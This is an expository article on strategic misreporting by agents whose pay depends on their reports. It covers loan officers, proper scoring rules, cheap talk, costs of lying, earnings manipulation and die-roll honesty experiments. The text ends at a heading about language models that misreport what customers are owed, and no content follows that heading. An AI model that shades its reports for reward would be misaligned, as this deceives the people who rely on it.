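# Strategic misreporting by agents whose payment depends on reported outcomes

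## What does it mean for pay to depend on a reported outcome?

Strategic misreporting means reporting something other than what one believes in order to earn more. It can arise when one party, the agent, observes something and reports it to another, the payer, who relies on the report, and the agent's income depends on the report or on what follows from it. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Economists treat the subject as a branch of the principal–agent problem, which concerns what happens when someone acts on another's behalf with different interests and better information. Meteorologists came to it separately, when they asked how to grade weather forecasters without encouraging them to report forecasts they don't believe.

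A bank's loan officers, for example, check applicants' finances, then approve the application or send it to a manager. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Loan Officers*, some officers earn a flat salary, others earn a base salary plus a commission on the loans they originate, and some earn extra for the number of loans or for how well the loans perform. The difficulty for the bank, according to Cole, Kanz and Klapper's *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, is that officers allocate its money using private information and risk judgements that it cannot independently verify.

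For a single loan application, the ground truth is whether the borrower repays. The officer's belief is the probability of repayment they privately assign after reading the file, say 0.7. The report is whatever the officer enters in the bank's system, which might be 0.7, 0.9, or just "approve". The payout is what the officer earns as a result. When the officer reports, their belief is already fixed and they can't control the ground truth, so they can choose only the report.

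### Misreports, honest errors and shirking

A misreport is a report that differs from the agent's own belief, whether or not it also differs from the ground truth. Suppose the officer believes the probability of repayment is 0.7 but enters 0.9 because that gets the loan approved and approval earns a commission. This is a misreport even if the borrower repays in full. If the officer believes the probability is 0.9, enters 0.9 and the borrower defaults, the officer has made an honest error at worst, and may have made none, since a probability of 0.9 allows for one default in ten.

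Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, likewise defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, even if it turns out to be true. People mostly use the word this way. Sobel cites an experiment by Coleman and Kay, who asked people to judge eight short stories that varied in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker thought it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. The four stories that people most often classed as lies were the four in which the speaker thought the statement was false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* lists the same requirement as one condition of the traditional definition of lying. "Misreport" is narrower than "lie" because it also requires that the false report pays.

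The bank's records may not show whether a loan officer is overconfident or deliberately inflating the estimates. Suppose two officers, one overconfident and one inflating, have identical records: each reported a 0.9 probability of repayment on a long run of loans, and 70% of those loans were repaid. If the bank abolishes the commission, the inflating officer's estimates should fall and the overconfident officer's should stay the same, provided the commission had not influenced the officers' beliefs. An experimenter who wants to detect misreporting therefore varies the payment while keeping the loan files the same.

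An officer who shirks enters the bank's usual repayment rate without opening the file. The officer believes that figure, having learned nothing that would change it, so the report is honest but nearly useless. A payment rule that stops misreporting may therefore not stop shirking.

### Four ways to tie pay to a report

In the crudest arrangement, pay depends only on the report itself. For example, a bank might give officers a bonus for every file they rate as low risk, without later checking the ratings. An officer who responds only to the bonus will rate every file low risk, whatever it contains, so the bank will learn nothing from the ratings.

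When a loan officer earns a commission per loan, pay depends on the decision that the report triggers. Only the side of the approval bar on which the reported number falls matters to the officer's pay, so the officer has an incentive to push reports over the bar. Game theorists call the pure case cheap talk. As Sobel describes it, neither side's payoff depends directly on the message, only on the action it leads to. The distortion can be selective. If the bar is 0.8, an officer who believes 0.7 can gain a commission by exaggerating, while one who believes 0.95 has no reason to exaggerate because an honest report already clears the bar.

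A bank can also wait for the outcome and pay according to how well the officer's report or decision matches it. This gives the officer a reason to care about the true outcome, though the incentive may be too weak or too strong. In an experiment with Indian loan officers, Cole and colleagues used a baseline contract that paid 20 rupees for approving a loan that performed, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for declining. An officer who wants the highest expected pay will approve any loan they believe has a repayment probability above 0.5, because 20 times that probability exceeds the 10 rupees for declining. Suppose the bank earns 20 on a repaid loan and loses 80 on a default, so that it breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.8. If the officer believes the probability is 0.7, they will approve the loan because they expect 14 rupees from approving and 10 from declining,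 even though the bank expects to lose 10 at that probability.

Finally, pay can depend on rank, as when the bank gives a prize to the officer with the best record of the quarter. This gives officers an incentive to finish ahead of their colleagues, which may mean reporting bolder numbers than they believe. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) observe in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that most real-world forecasting takes the form of a competition for the top places, and that direct payment by score is rare outside experimental labs.

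Real contracts often mix these arrangements. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study an agent who is paid twice for the same report, once for its accuracy and once for the approval it wins.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that sets an agent's payment from the probability the agent stated and the outcome that followed. A payer would want a rule under which agents can't expect to gain by misreporting their beliefs. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition of these rules, which are called proper. A rule is proper if, whatever the agent believes, reporting that belief gives an expected score at least as high as any other report, with the expectation taken under that belief. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected score.

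A flat salary is proper only in the weak sense, since the officer loses nothing by reporting honestly but has no reason to do so either. People who praise proper scoring rules as a cure for misreporting nearly always mean strictly proper ones, and some works, including *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), reserve the word "proper" for them. Economists use a broader term, incentive compatible, for any payment rule under which honest reporting is the agent's best choice.

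The best-known example is the quadratic rule. Let r be the stated probability of repayment, and let x be 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if not. The score is 1 − (r − x)². An officer who believes 0.7 faces these prospects:

| Stated probability | Score if repaid | Score if defaulted | Expected score at belief 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
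| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The officer's expected pay, shown in the last column, is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 for the honest report and 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.75 for a report of 0.9. Seven times in ten the borrower repays, and the officer who reported 0.9 earns 0.08 more than with an honest report. The other three times the officer earns 0.32 less, which more than outweighs the gains.

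The same holds for any belief p. The expected score is 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)², and the agent controls only the last term, which is zero when r equals p and grows with the square of the gap. A gap of 0.2 lowers the expected score by 0.04, as in the table. A gap of 0.05 lowers it by 0.0025, a quarter of one percent of the maximum score, so the penalty for shading a report slightly is very small.

A payment rule can look just as sensible and still reward misreporting. Suppose the bank pays the officer the probability placed on whatever actually happened, so that a report of 0.7 earns 0.7 if the borrower repays and 0.3 if not. If the officer believes the probability of repayment is 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while reporting 1 earns 0.7. The officer therefore maximizes expected pay by claiming certainty about every borrower who seems more likely than not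 to repay. Gneiting and Raftery call this rule the linear score and reject it as improper despite its intuitive appeal.

The arithmetic in the table assumes an agent who cares only about the average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) shows that a cautious agent can prefer to misreport, using a quadratic rule that pays up to 100. An analyst who believes an event has a 0.75 probability expects 81.25 from an honest report but may end up with 43.75. A report of 0.5 pays 75 whether or not the event happens. A sufficiently cautious analyst takes the certain 75, so the rule is no longer proper for that person.

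A proper rule also does not guarantee that the officer will read an applicant's file. Suppose 70% of a bank's applicants repay, and a careful reading raises the officer's estimate of the chance of repayment to 0.9 for half of them and lowers it to 0.5 for the rest. Without reading, the officer reports 0.7 and expects a score of 0.79. After reading, the officer expects 0.91 on the good files and 0.75 on the doubtful ones, an average of 0.83. Reading therefore raises the expected score by 0.04 per file, or 4 rupees if a perfect score pays 100. An officer who values the time at more than that will not read the file and will honestly report 0.7. Liu and Saona note more generally that proper rules can differ widely in how much they reward an agent for becoming informed.

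### Accuracy and payout

The Brier score reverses the quadratic rule so that it measures error. It is (r − x)², the squared difference between the stated probability r and the outcome x, so lower is better. An officer who states a 0.9 probability of repayment scores 0.01 if the borrower repays and 0.81 if not. Analysts usually average the score over many reports.

The Brier score is named after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that arbitrary grading schemes pushed forecasters into "playing the system", and proposed squared error as a grade that would not. Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so the original score runs from 0 to 2, while the modern score for a yes-or-no event runs from 0 to 1. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The ten forecasts scored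 0.19, while forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42.

If the bank pays by the quadratic rule, payout is 1 minus the Brier score, so it rises with accuracy. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) states more exactly that a truthful forecaster's expected average quadratic score equals the forecaster's accuracy, up to a constant that depends on how unpredictable the events are. The constant matters when agents forecast different events. An officer who knows the exact odds on applicants with a 95% chance of repaying will average a Brier score of about 0.05, while an equally good officer handling applicants with a 60% chance will average 0.24. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of cases.

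Under other payment rules, a less accurate report can earn more. Suppose two officers judge the same ten applicants, six with a 90% chance of repaying and four with a 50% chance, and both read the files correctly. The bank approves anyone rated 0.8 or above and pays a commission on each approval. The honest officer reports 0.9 six times and 0.5 four times, earns six commissions, and has an expected Brier score of 0.154. The other officer reports 0.9 for everyone and earns ten commissions, two-thirds more, but has an expected Brier score of 0.218, which is worse because a higher score means less accurate forecasts.

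The bank knows both payouts immediately because it pays them, but it takes longer to learn how accurate the reports were. In the loan records that Cole and colleagues obtained from an Indian lender, the median loan ran for 36 months. More than 90% of defaults came in the first five months, but even that is a long time to hold back a month's commission. Defaults also reflect bad luck and bad economic conditions, so a handful of them is weak evidence of the judgement of the officer who approved the loans. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that banks do not observe repayment by people they refused, so any measure of error covers only the applicants who received loans. In the example above, the bank could eventually check all ten of the inflating officer's reports but only six of the honest officer's. If an officer wrongly rates a sound applicant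 at 0.5 and the bank turns that applicant away, there will be no repayment record to show the mistake.

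## When does a false report pay, and how large is the distortion?

A false report pays when it raises the agent's income by more than the lie costs the agent. The cost may be the expected fine from an audit, the work of forging supporting documents, or the agent's own dislike of lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) lists all three. The size of the lie depends on how quickly pay rises with the report and how quickly the cost rises with the lie.

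### Exaggerating a number

Suppose a branch manager knows that the branch sold t units last quarter and reports r units to head office, which pays a bonus of b for each unit reported. Lying costs the manager (k/2)(r − t)², where k measures how hard it is to lie. Because the formula squares the gap, doubling an exaggeration quadruples its cost. This would fit a manager who could easily hide a few invented sales among the real ones but not many.

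The manager ends up with br − (k/2)(r − t)². Exaggerating slightly more adds b per unit to the bonus and k(r − t) per unit to the cost, so the manager keeps going until the two are equal, at r = t + b/k. With a bonus of 10 per unit and k = 5, the manager reports two units more than the branch sold:

| Units invented | Extra bonus | Cost of lying | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
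| 2 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The exaggeration, b/k, does not depend on the true number, so managers of good and bad branches exaggerate by the same amount. Doubling the bonus doubles the exaggeration and quadruples the net gain, b²/(2k). Making lies ten times as costly cuts the exaggeration from 2 units to 0.2, but no increase in the cost eliminates it, because a very small exaggeration costs almost nothing and still earns the full bonus rate. With this kind of cost, the manager is completely honest only if the bonus is zero.

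The result changes if each invented unit costs the same amount. At a bonus of 10, the manager would invent none if each cost 12, and as many as head office would accept if each cost 8. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) studies constant costs among people who claim shares of an estate too small to pay them all. Suppose the estate is 100 and two claimants are owed 80 and 60. Under the Talmud's Contested Garment rule, they receive 60 and 40, and each extra unit that either one claims brings half a unit more. If the first claimant asks for 90 instead of 80, the award rises from 60 to 65. A false claim doesn't pay if supporting it costs at least 0.5 per extra unit claimed.

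But proving a true claim also costs something, and if it cost more than 0.5 per unit, claimants would ask for less than they were owed. Zumer and colleagues prove that a division rule makes everyone claim honestly exactly when each unit of false claim costs at least the most a claimant can gain from it, and each unit of true claim costs no more than the least a claimant can gain from it. Courts most often divide in proportion to claims, and this rule meets the test only if proving a true claim is free and each unit of false claim costs at least a full unit.

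### Approving or declining

A loan officer who can only approve or decline applicants chooses how doubtful an applicant to approve, and has no number to exaggerate. Suppose the bank pays the officer v for each approval and takes back L if the borrower defaults, and the officer believes the borrower will repay with probability q. Approving earns the officer v − (1 − q)L on average and declining earns nothing, so the officer approves when q is above 1 − v/L.

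With a commission of 20 and a penalty of 40, the cutoff is 0.5, so the officer approves exactly those applicants who are more likely than not to repay. This minimizes the number of wrong decisions if approving a defaulter and rejecting a good borrower each count as one error. A penalty of 100 raises the cutoff to 0.8, which is too strict by the same count because the officer rejects people with a 75% chance of repaying. If there is no penalty, or the penalty is smaller than the commission, the officer approves everyone because even a certain default leaves the officer with a profit.

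A bank may care more about money than about the number of errors. The bank in the previous section's example earned 20 on a repaid loan and lost 80 on a default. A commission of 20 with a penalty of 100 leaves the officer with 20 after a repayment and −80 after a default, the same amounts the bank gains or loses. The cutoff of 0.8 is right for that bank, even though it produces more wrong decisions than a cutoff of 0.5.

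### How much accuracy the extra pay costs

Now suppose there is no penalty, and the officer's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are correct on average, so 40% of the applicants rated 0.4 would repay. If the officer approves everyone above a cutoff c, the average payout per applicant is v(1 − c).

Accuracy here means the share of decisions that are right. The officer approves a share 1 − c of applicants, who repay with an average probability of (1 + c)/2, and declines a share c, who would default with an average probability of 1 − c/2. Multiplying and adding gives an accuracy of 1/2 + c − c². With a commission of 20, the officer faces these choices:

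| Cutoff | Share approved | Payout per applicant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 8 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 10 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 12 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 14 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 16 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 18 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 100% | 20 | 0.50 |

Moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the payout by a fifth and lowers accuracy by one percentage point. The officer changes the decision for only a tenth of applicants, whose average repayment probability is 0.45. Approving them is right 45% of the time, while declining them would have been right 55% of the time, so the officer loses ten points of accuracy on a tenth of the cases, or one point overall. Moving the cutoff from 0.1 to 0 also changes a tenth of the decisions, but it lowers accuracy by nine points because those applicants repay only 5% of the time. Accuracy at cutoff c is 0.75 − (0.5 − c)², so the loss grows with the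 square of the distance from the honest cutoff, while the payout grows linearly.

The small loss in accuracy is also hard to detect. Even if the bank checked the outcome of every decision, it would need about 7,500 cases for a one-point drop in accuracy to reach two standard errors. The rise in approvals from 50% to 60% would reach two standard errors after about 100 cases. But a high approval rate is a warning sign only if the bank knows that the officer's applicants were no better than other officers' applicants. The table also shows that, of two officers with an accuracy of 0.74, the one who is too lenient earns 50% more than the one who is too strict.

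A small drop in accuracy can come with a large loss of money. When the cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.4, wrongly declined borrowers fall from 12.5 to 8 per hundred applicants, while approved defaulters rise from 12.5 to 18, so accuracy drops by only one percentage point. But for the bank that earns 20 on a repayment and loses 80 on a default, the average loss per applicant grows from 2.5 to 6. A small departure from the honest cutoff costs a payer little only if that cutoff was already the best one for that payer.

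Officers may also value being right, out of professional pride or because it helps their careers. If an officer values each correct decision at A, approving is worth v + Aq and declining is worth A(1 − q), so the officer approves when q is above (1 − v/A)/2. With a commission of 20, an officer who values a correct decision at 200, ten times the commission, uses a cutoff of 0.45 and so still leans slightly toward approval. The cutoff falls to 0.4 for an officer who values a correct decision at 100, and to 0.25 for one who values it at 40. An officer who values it at 20 or less approves everyone.

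### Why reports cluster at a threshold

Companies often pay a fixed bonus for reaching a target. Suppose the branch manager gets 10 for reporting at least 50 units and nothing more for further units, with the same cost of lying as before. A manager who sold 49 units gains by reporting 50, because the lie costs only 2.5. One who sold 48 breaks even, because the lie costs 10. One who sold 47 reports truthfully, because the lie would cost 22.5. Managers who sold 50 or more have no reason to lie.

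If ten managers sold each number of units from 45 to 54, and those who break even choose to lie, head office receives ten reports at each number up to 47, none at 48 or 49, thirty at the target of 50, and ten at each number above. A bonus of B leads every manager who falls short by √(2B/k) units or less to report meeting the target, so quadrupling the bonus to 40 would double that distance from two units to four.

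Company accounts show a similar pattern around zero profit. *Can Earnings Manipulation Create Value* cites a 1997 estimate by Burgstahler and Dichev that 30 to 44% of firms with small losses before any manipulation managed their earnings to show a profit. It also cites Yu, Du and Sun (2004), who found manipulation around two thresholds among Chinese firms. Results clustered just above a target are only weak evidence of misreporting, because managers close to the target may also work harder or cut prices to make the last few sales.

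Crocker and Slemrod (2006), in *The Economics of Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Compensation*, describe a bonus plan with several such steps at Nortel, a Canadian telecommunications company. Executives would get 20% of their target bonus if the company made a profit in one quarter before the end of 2003, another 40% for two profitable quarters in a row, and the last 40% for four in a row by the end of 2004. Nortel reported a profit for the first half of 2003 and paid selected officers more than $50 million. In April 2004 it announced that it would restate its earnings downward, and it fired its chief executive. It fired seven more executives that August, saying they should have known that the figures broke accounting rules. That is a weaker charge than falsifying the figures to earn the bonus.

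### When lying costs nothing

As k falls toward zero, the exaggeration b/k grows without limit, and a payer who understands this stops believing the reported numbers. The agent may still be able to convey some information if the two sides' interests partly overlap, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) derives how much.

Suppose the branch manager knows local demand, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and head office decides how much stock to send. Head office wants the stock to equal demand, and the manager wants 0.1 more. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the difference between the stock sent and the amount it wants. The manager's report affects these losses only through head office's decision. If head office believed exact figures, a manager who saw demand of 0.4 would report 0.5, so head office can't keep believing them.

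The manager can still credibly report "low" for demand below 0.3 and "high" for demand above it. Head office then sets stock at the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A manager who sees demand of exactly 0.3 wants stock of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either level, and so is indifferent between the two reports. At any other demand, the manager prefers the stock level that a truthful report produces and has no reason to misreport. Head office's average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 with no report.

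Crawford and Sobel showed that this pattern holds under much more general assumptions. In every equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the agent in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gave a correct proof of the same theorem in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*.

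The number of intervals falls as interests diverge. Under the formula that Kartik restates for this example, the reports of a manager who wants 0.01 too much stock can distinguish up to seven levels of demand. The limit is three at 0.05 and two at 0.1, and from 0.25 upward the reports carry no information. Each interval is wider than the one below it by four times the disagreement, so the manager's reports are vaguest where demand is high.

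### When the payer can undo the exaggeration

Kartik adds a cost of lying to this setting. Suppose this cost is the squared difference between the demand the manager claims and the true demand, and the disagreement is still 0.1. In the equilibria that Kartik studies, almost every manager exaggerates. The exaggeration rises with demand toward a limit equal to the disagreement divided by the coefficient on the cost of lying, which is 0.1 here. A manager who sees demand of 0.4 claims about 0.5, and head office expects the exaggeration and sends 0.4.

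Head office can correct for exaggeration only until claims reach the maximum of 1, because managers with high demand can't all claim more than those just below them. Solving Kartik's equations for this case gives a cutoff at a demand of about 0.86. Every manager above the cutoff claims 1, and head office sends each of them 0.93. Below the cutoff, head office learns the exact demand, whereas it would learn only "low" or "high" if lying carried no penalty. Reports approach the truth as the penalty becomes very large, and almost everyone claims 1 as it approaches zero.

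Managers can gain from exaggerating even when head office sees through it, because head office discounts honest reports too. In the sales bonus example, suppose head office knows that everyone adds two units, so it subtracts two from each report and pays 10 per unit on the rest. A manager with true sales of t who exaggerates by two gets a bonus of 10t, bears a cost of 10 and keeps 10t − 10. A manager who alone reports honestly keeps 10(t − 2), or 10t − 20, which is 10 less. If everyone reported honestly and head office believed them, each manager would keep 10t, so the exaggeration wastes 10 per manager without deceiving anyone.

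Readers can undo an exaggeration only if each report corresponds to one true value. Crocker and Slemrod note that investors who understand a manager's incentives can work out true profit from reported profit, as long as reported profit always rises with true profit. In the sales example with a target of 50, the thirty reports of exactly 50 come from managers who sold 48, 49 or 50 units, so a reader can't tell which figure is true for any one of them. Similarly, an officer's "approve" is the same for an applicant rated 0.45 as for one rated 0.95.

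The correction also fails if agents differ in their cost of lying and the payer doesn't know each agent's cost. At a bonus of 10, a report of 12 could come from a manager who sold 10 units and has k = 5, or from one who sold 11 and has k = 10. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) describe work by Frankel and Kartik and by Ball that reaches this conclusion for scores that agents can game. Gaming does not distort the information in a score if the payer knows each agent's ability to game it, but if that ability is private, a high score may reflect skill at gaming instead of the quality the payer wants to measure.

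### Why a payer may tolerate some falsification

Head office could stop the exaggeration by paying a flat salary, but the manager may then have no reason to sell. Suppose effort can add e real sales at a personal cost of (5/2)e², and each real sale is worth 20 to the company. The bonus is the same for real and invented sales, so a manager on 10 per unit makes two extra real sales and invents two more. Subtracting the manager's costs of 10 for effort and 10 for lying from the 40 that the real sales are worth leaves a joint gain of 20, which the company and the manager can divide by adjusting the base salary.

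| Bonus per unit | Extra real sales | Invented sales | Value of real sales | Cost of effort | Cost of lying | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 15 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 15 | 3 | 3 | 60 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 15 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

With the best bonus, 10 per sale, the agent invents two sales. If lying were impossible, the company would do best to pay the full 20 per sale, for a joint gain of 40. Because the agent can lie, the company lowers the bonus, which reduces real effort and still doesn't eliminate lying.

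Crocker and Slemrod prove a more general version of this result for managers whose bonuses depend on reported profit. No such bonus can induce a manager both to maximize profit and to report it honestly, so an efficient contract allows some manipulation. In their example, where profit ranges from 0 to 1, the manager reports the truth at both ends of the range and exaggerates most when profit is about 0.37. They also find that giving the manager a larger ownership stake reduces manipulation because it reduces the need for a bonus. A manager who owned the whole firm would have no reason to lie, but few managers can afford to buy the firm.

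This is consistent with the revelation principle, the theorem in contract theory that whatever a contract can achieve, the payer can also achieve with one under which the agent reveals the truth. Crocker and Slemrod reconcile the two by separating the manager's truthful message from the published earnings report. In their mathematical version of the contract, the manager first discloses the true profit, and the contract then assigns a bonus and an inflated earnings report for that profit. The disclosure is only a device for finding the best bonus schedule. In practice, the manager sees the schedule, chooses the inflated report and takes the bonus that goes with it.

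Lacker and Weinberg (1989) had reached a related conclusion earlier in *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification*, which studies how a risk-averse agent with an uncertain income shares risk with a risk-neutral partner. The agent can falsify the income at a cost. For a broad class of such costs, the best contract that gives the agent no reason to falsify is flat over a range of low incomes, then rises by less than one unit for each additional unit of income. The best contract overall may involve falsification, though never at the highest incomes. The paper also gives conditions under which the falsification-free contract is the best overall.

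Honesty can also cost the payer money directly, because an agent who knows something the payer doesn't can often get extra pay for revealing it. Economists call this extra pay an information rent. Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare (1995) show in *Costly Distortion of Information in Agency Problems* that a payer can always write a contract that prevents falsification, but the rents under it may be so high that the payer prefers to let the agent waste some resources on lying.

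Crocker and Tennyson (2002), in *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies*, study liability insurers facing claimants who can exaggerate their losses in ways no audit would reveal. The insurer's best response is to raise its payment by less than a dollar for each extra dollar claimed, which lowers the reward for exaggerating. Claimants with large genuine losses bear part of the cost, and the prospect that they will sue limits how much the insurer can hold down payments.

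In some settings, falsification helps the payer. Perez-Richet and Skreta study a payer who wants to approve every case above some standard and reject the rest, as a regulator does when testing cars for emissions. In the sales example, the company wanted to reward managers who sold at least 50 units, but a target of 50 also rewarded those who sold 48 or 49. If it raises the target to 52, managers who sold 50 or 51 units will exaggerate to reach it, but those who sold 49 will not find the lie worthwhile. The bonus then goes to every manager who sold at least 50 units and to no one else. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that the best test works this way, with an official standard stricter than the payer's real one, so that agents with good cases falsify their results to meet it.

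The remedy weakens as the cost of falsification falls. When agents with bad cases can meet even the highest possible standard by falsifying, the payer has to approve some bad cases at random, often enough that these agents don't bother to falsify. At still lower costs, the payer must also reject some good cases. If falsification is free, the payer learns nothing useful from the test unless the payer can detect falsification.

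Falsification can also make a reported result reflect effort more closely than honest reporting would. Povel and Strobl (2019), in *Lying to Speak the Truth*, consider a manager who works hard but gets a poor interim result by chance. If the manager reports a good result instead, the report better reflects that effort. The argument depends on a contract that leads hard-working managers, but not idle ones, to manipulate their results. Povel and Strobl's contract does this by also tying pay to the firm's eventual value.

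## How much do people and language models misreport in controlled experiments?

In the models above, the theorist chooses the cost of lying. To measure it in real people, experimenters pay them according to a report that nobody can check. Participants face no audit and have no documents to forge, so only their own reluctance to lie can keep them from claiming the maximum.

### A private roll of a die

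In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) gave students in Zurich a die to roll in private. The students reported their first roll on a computer and received that number in Swiss francs, or nothing for a six. The experimenters stayed out of the room and encouraged the students to roll again to check that the die was fair, so they could not tell from the die whether a student had reported the first roll truthfully.

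This design hides every individual lie but reveals lying in the group, because honest reports would divide about evenly among the six payouts. The 389 students who took part for the first time in the basic version claimed these amounts:

| Payout claimed (francs) | Share of students | Share if all were honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 7.2% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 11.6% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 12.6% | 16.7% |
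| 4 | 27.2% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 35.0% | 16.7% |

The 6.4% of students who claimed nothing had presumably rolled a six and admitted it. About one in six honest students would roll a six, so Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi multiplied 6.4% by six and estimated that up to 39% of the students were honest. They also estimated that at most 22% would have claimed five francs whatever they rolled. That is more than the 18-point excess of fives in the table because about a sixth of those students would have actually rolled a five.

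Claims of four francs were also too common, so some students lied but stopped short of the maximum. A cost that depends only on the size of the lie, like the one in the sales example, can't explain this. If every student added two francs to the true amount, those who rolled a two would claim four, but those who rolled a four would claim the maximum of five, so four francs would still get only a sixth of the claims. The same limit applies if students add different amounts, because at most a sixth of each group would claim four.

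People may avoid claiming the maximum because it looks suspicious, which would help explain the pattern. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked 41 newcomers to guess what others had claimed. On average, the newcomers guessed that 28% had claimed five francs and 17% had claimed four. Honest die rolls would produce each amount about 17% of the time, so a claim of four looked honest to them. Some students may also have wanted to avoid seeming greedy. When 34 students could choose a payment from zero to five francs without rolling a die, five took less than the maximum.

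### Results from 90 studies

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combines data from 90 studies of this kind, some using coins instead of dice, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. It compares them on a scale where 0 is the average report if everyone is honest and 1 is the average if everyone claims the maximum. The overall average was 0.234, so participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

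The Zurich students lied more, averaging 3.52 francs. Honest reports would average 2.50 and maximal lies 5, so the students scored 0.41 on the same scale. The highest country average was around 0.5, and women averaged 0.06 less than men.

Participants' average reports stayed about the same when the most they could gain by lying increased 500-fold, from a few cents to $50. This comparison is mostly between different experiments with different participants, but Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tripled the payouts within one experiment and found no significant change.

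These results conflict with models in which lying has no downside, which predict that everyone claims five francs and that a claim of five is therefore true only one time in six. If everyone in Zurich who rolled a five reported it, a claim of five there was true almost half the time. A claim of zero was almost certainly true. A payer can therefore learn something from reports that nobody can verify, even when every agent gains by inflating them.

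The sales example doesn't fit the data either, because in that model tripling the bonus triples the exaggeration. A better fit would be a population in which some people lie for a few cents, others refuse to lie for $50, and few have a price in between. The data can't show how many of those who refuse $50 would also refuse a year's commission.

### Being honest and looking honest

Some people dislike lying, and some dislike being seen as liars. Both motives lower reports in a die-roll experiment, so the basic design can't separate them. Abeler and colleagues expressed a wide range of possible motives as formal models, worked out where the models' predictions differ, and ran new experiments to test them.

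One approach is to have participants draw a numbered chip from an envelope in private and vary the odds, so that the high number is on one chip in ten for some participants and on six in ten for others. If people who draw the low number care only about telling the truth, the odds should not affect what they report. If they care about how they look, lying is easier when high numbers are common, because a high claim then arouses less suspicion. Abeler and colleagues found that people lied more when high numbers were common.

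Some experiments let the experimenter see the true result, for instance by having a computer draw the number. This should deter people who care about appearing honest, since the experimenter can identify each lie, but it shouldn't affect people who care only about being honest. Participants did lie less when the experimenter could see the draw.

Concern about the experimenter's opinion can't explain all the honesty, however. In one version of the Zurich experiment, students took their winnings from an envelope of coins, then sealed the envelope and dropped it in a box, so nobody could tell what any particular student had claimed. They claimed about as much as students whose envelopes the experimenter could trace. Abeler and colleagues conclude that the main motives are a preference for being honest and a preference for being seen as honest.

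The difference matters when a payer decides what to monitor. An agent who cares about appearing honest will misreport less if the payer can compare reports with the truth, even without a fine. The agent may also exaggerate only as far as the report stays plausible, and such reports are the hardest to catch.

### Does honesty last when people report repeatedly?

Most participants in these experiments made only one report, whereas a loan officer files hundreds. Some of the experiments that Abeler and colleagues collected asked for repeated reports, up to 60, and average behaviour didn't change as participants made more of them. In the repeated coin-flip experiments, fewer than one participant in 20 claimed the winning side every time.

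The Zurich experiment is less reassuring. It ran at the end of other experiments, so 111 students happened to take part twice, in separate sessions. The share of these students claiming four or five francs rose from 52% the first time to 77% the second, or from 0.26 to 0.61 on the scale that Abeler and colleagues use, with the basic payouts. They had behaved much like everyone else the first time, so the rise probably doesn't come from dishonest students being more likely to return.

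These findings may not conflict. Someone who makes 60 reports in one sitting has no chance to hear what others did or to learn that nothing happens to people who lie, while a student who comes back weeks or months later has had the chance to do both. Office work is more like the second case, which suggests that single-session experiments understate misreporting among experienced staff. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from 111 students at one laboratory.

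Other differences between the laboratory and the office could make officers misreport more or less than students. The student knows what the die showed, while an officer who believes a borrower has a 0.7 chance of repaying can let the estimate drift toward 0.8 without feeling dishonest. But the officer may be found out and fired, and the officer's exaggerations harm an employer, whereas the student's lies only take money from a research budget. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tested whether harm to others matters by giving the unclaimed francs to another student. Reports fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant.

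### Language models that know what the customer is owed

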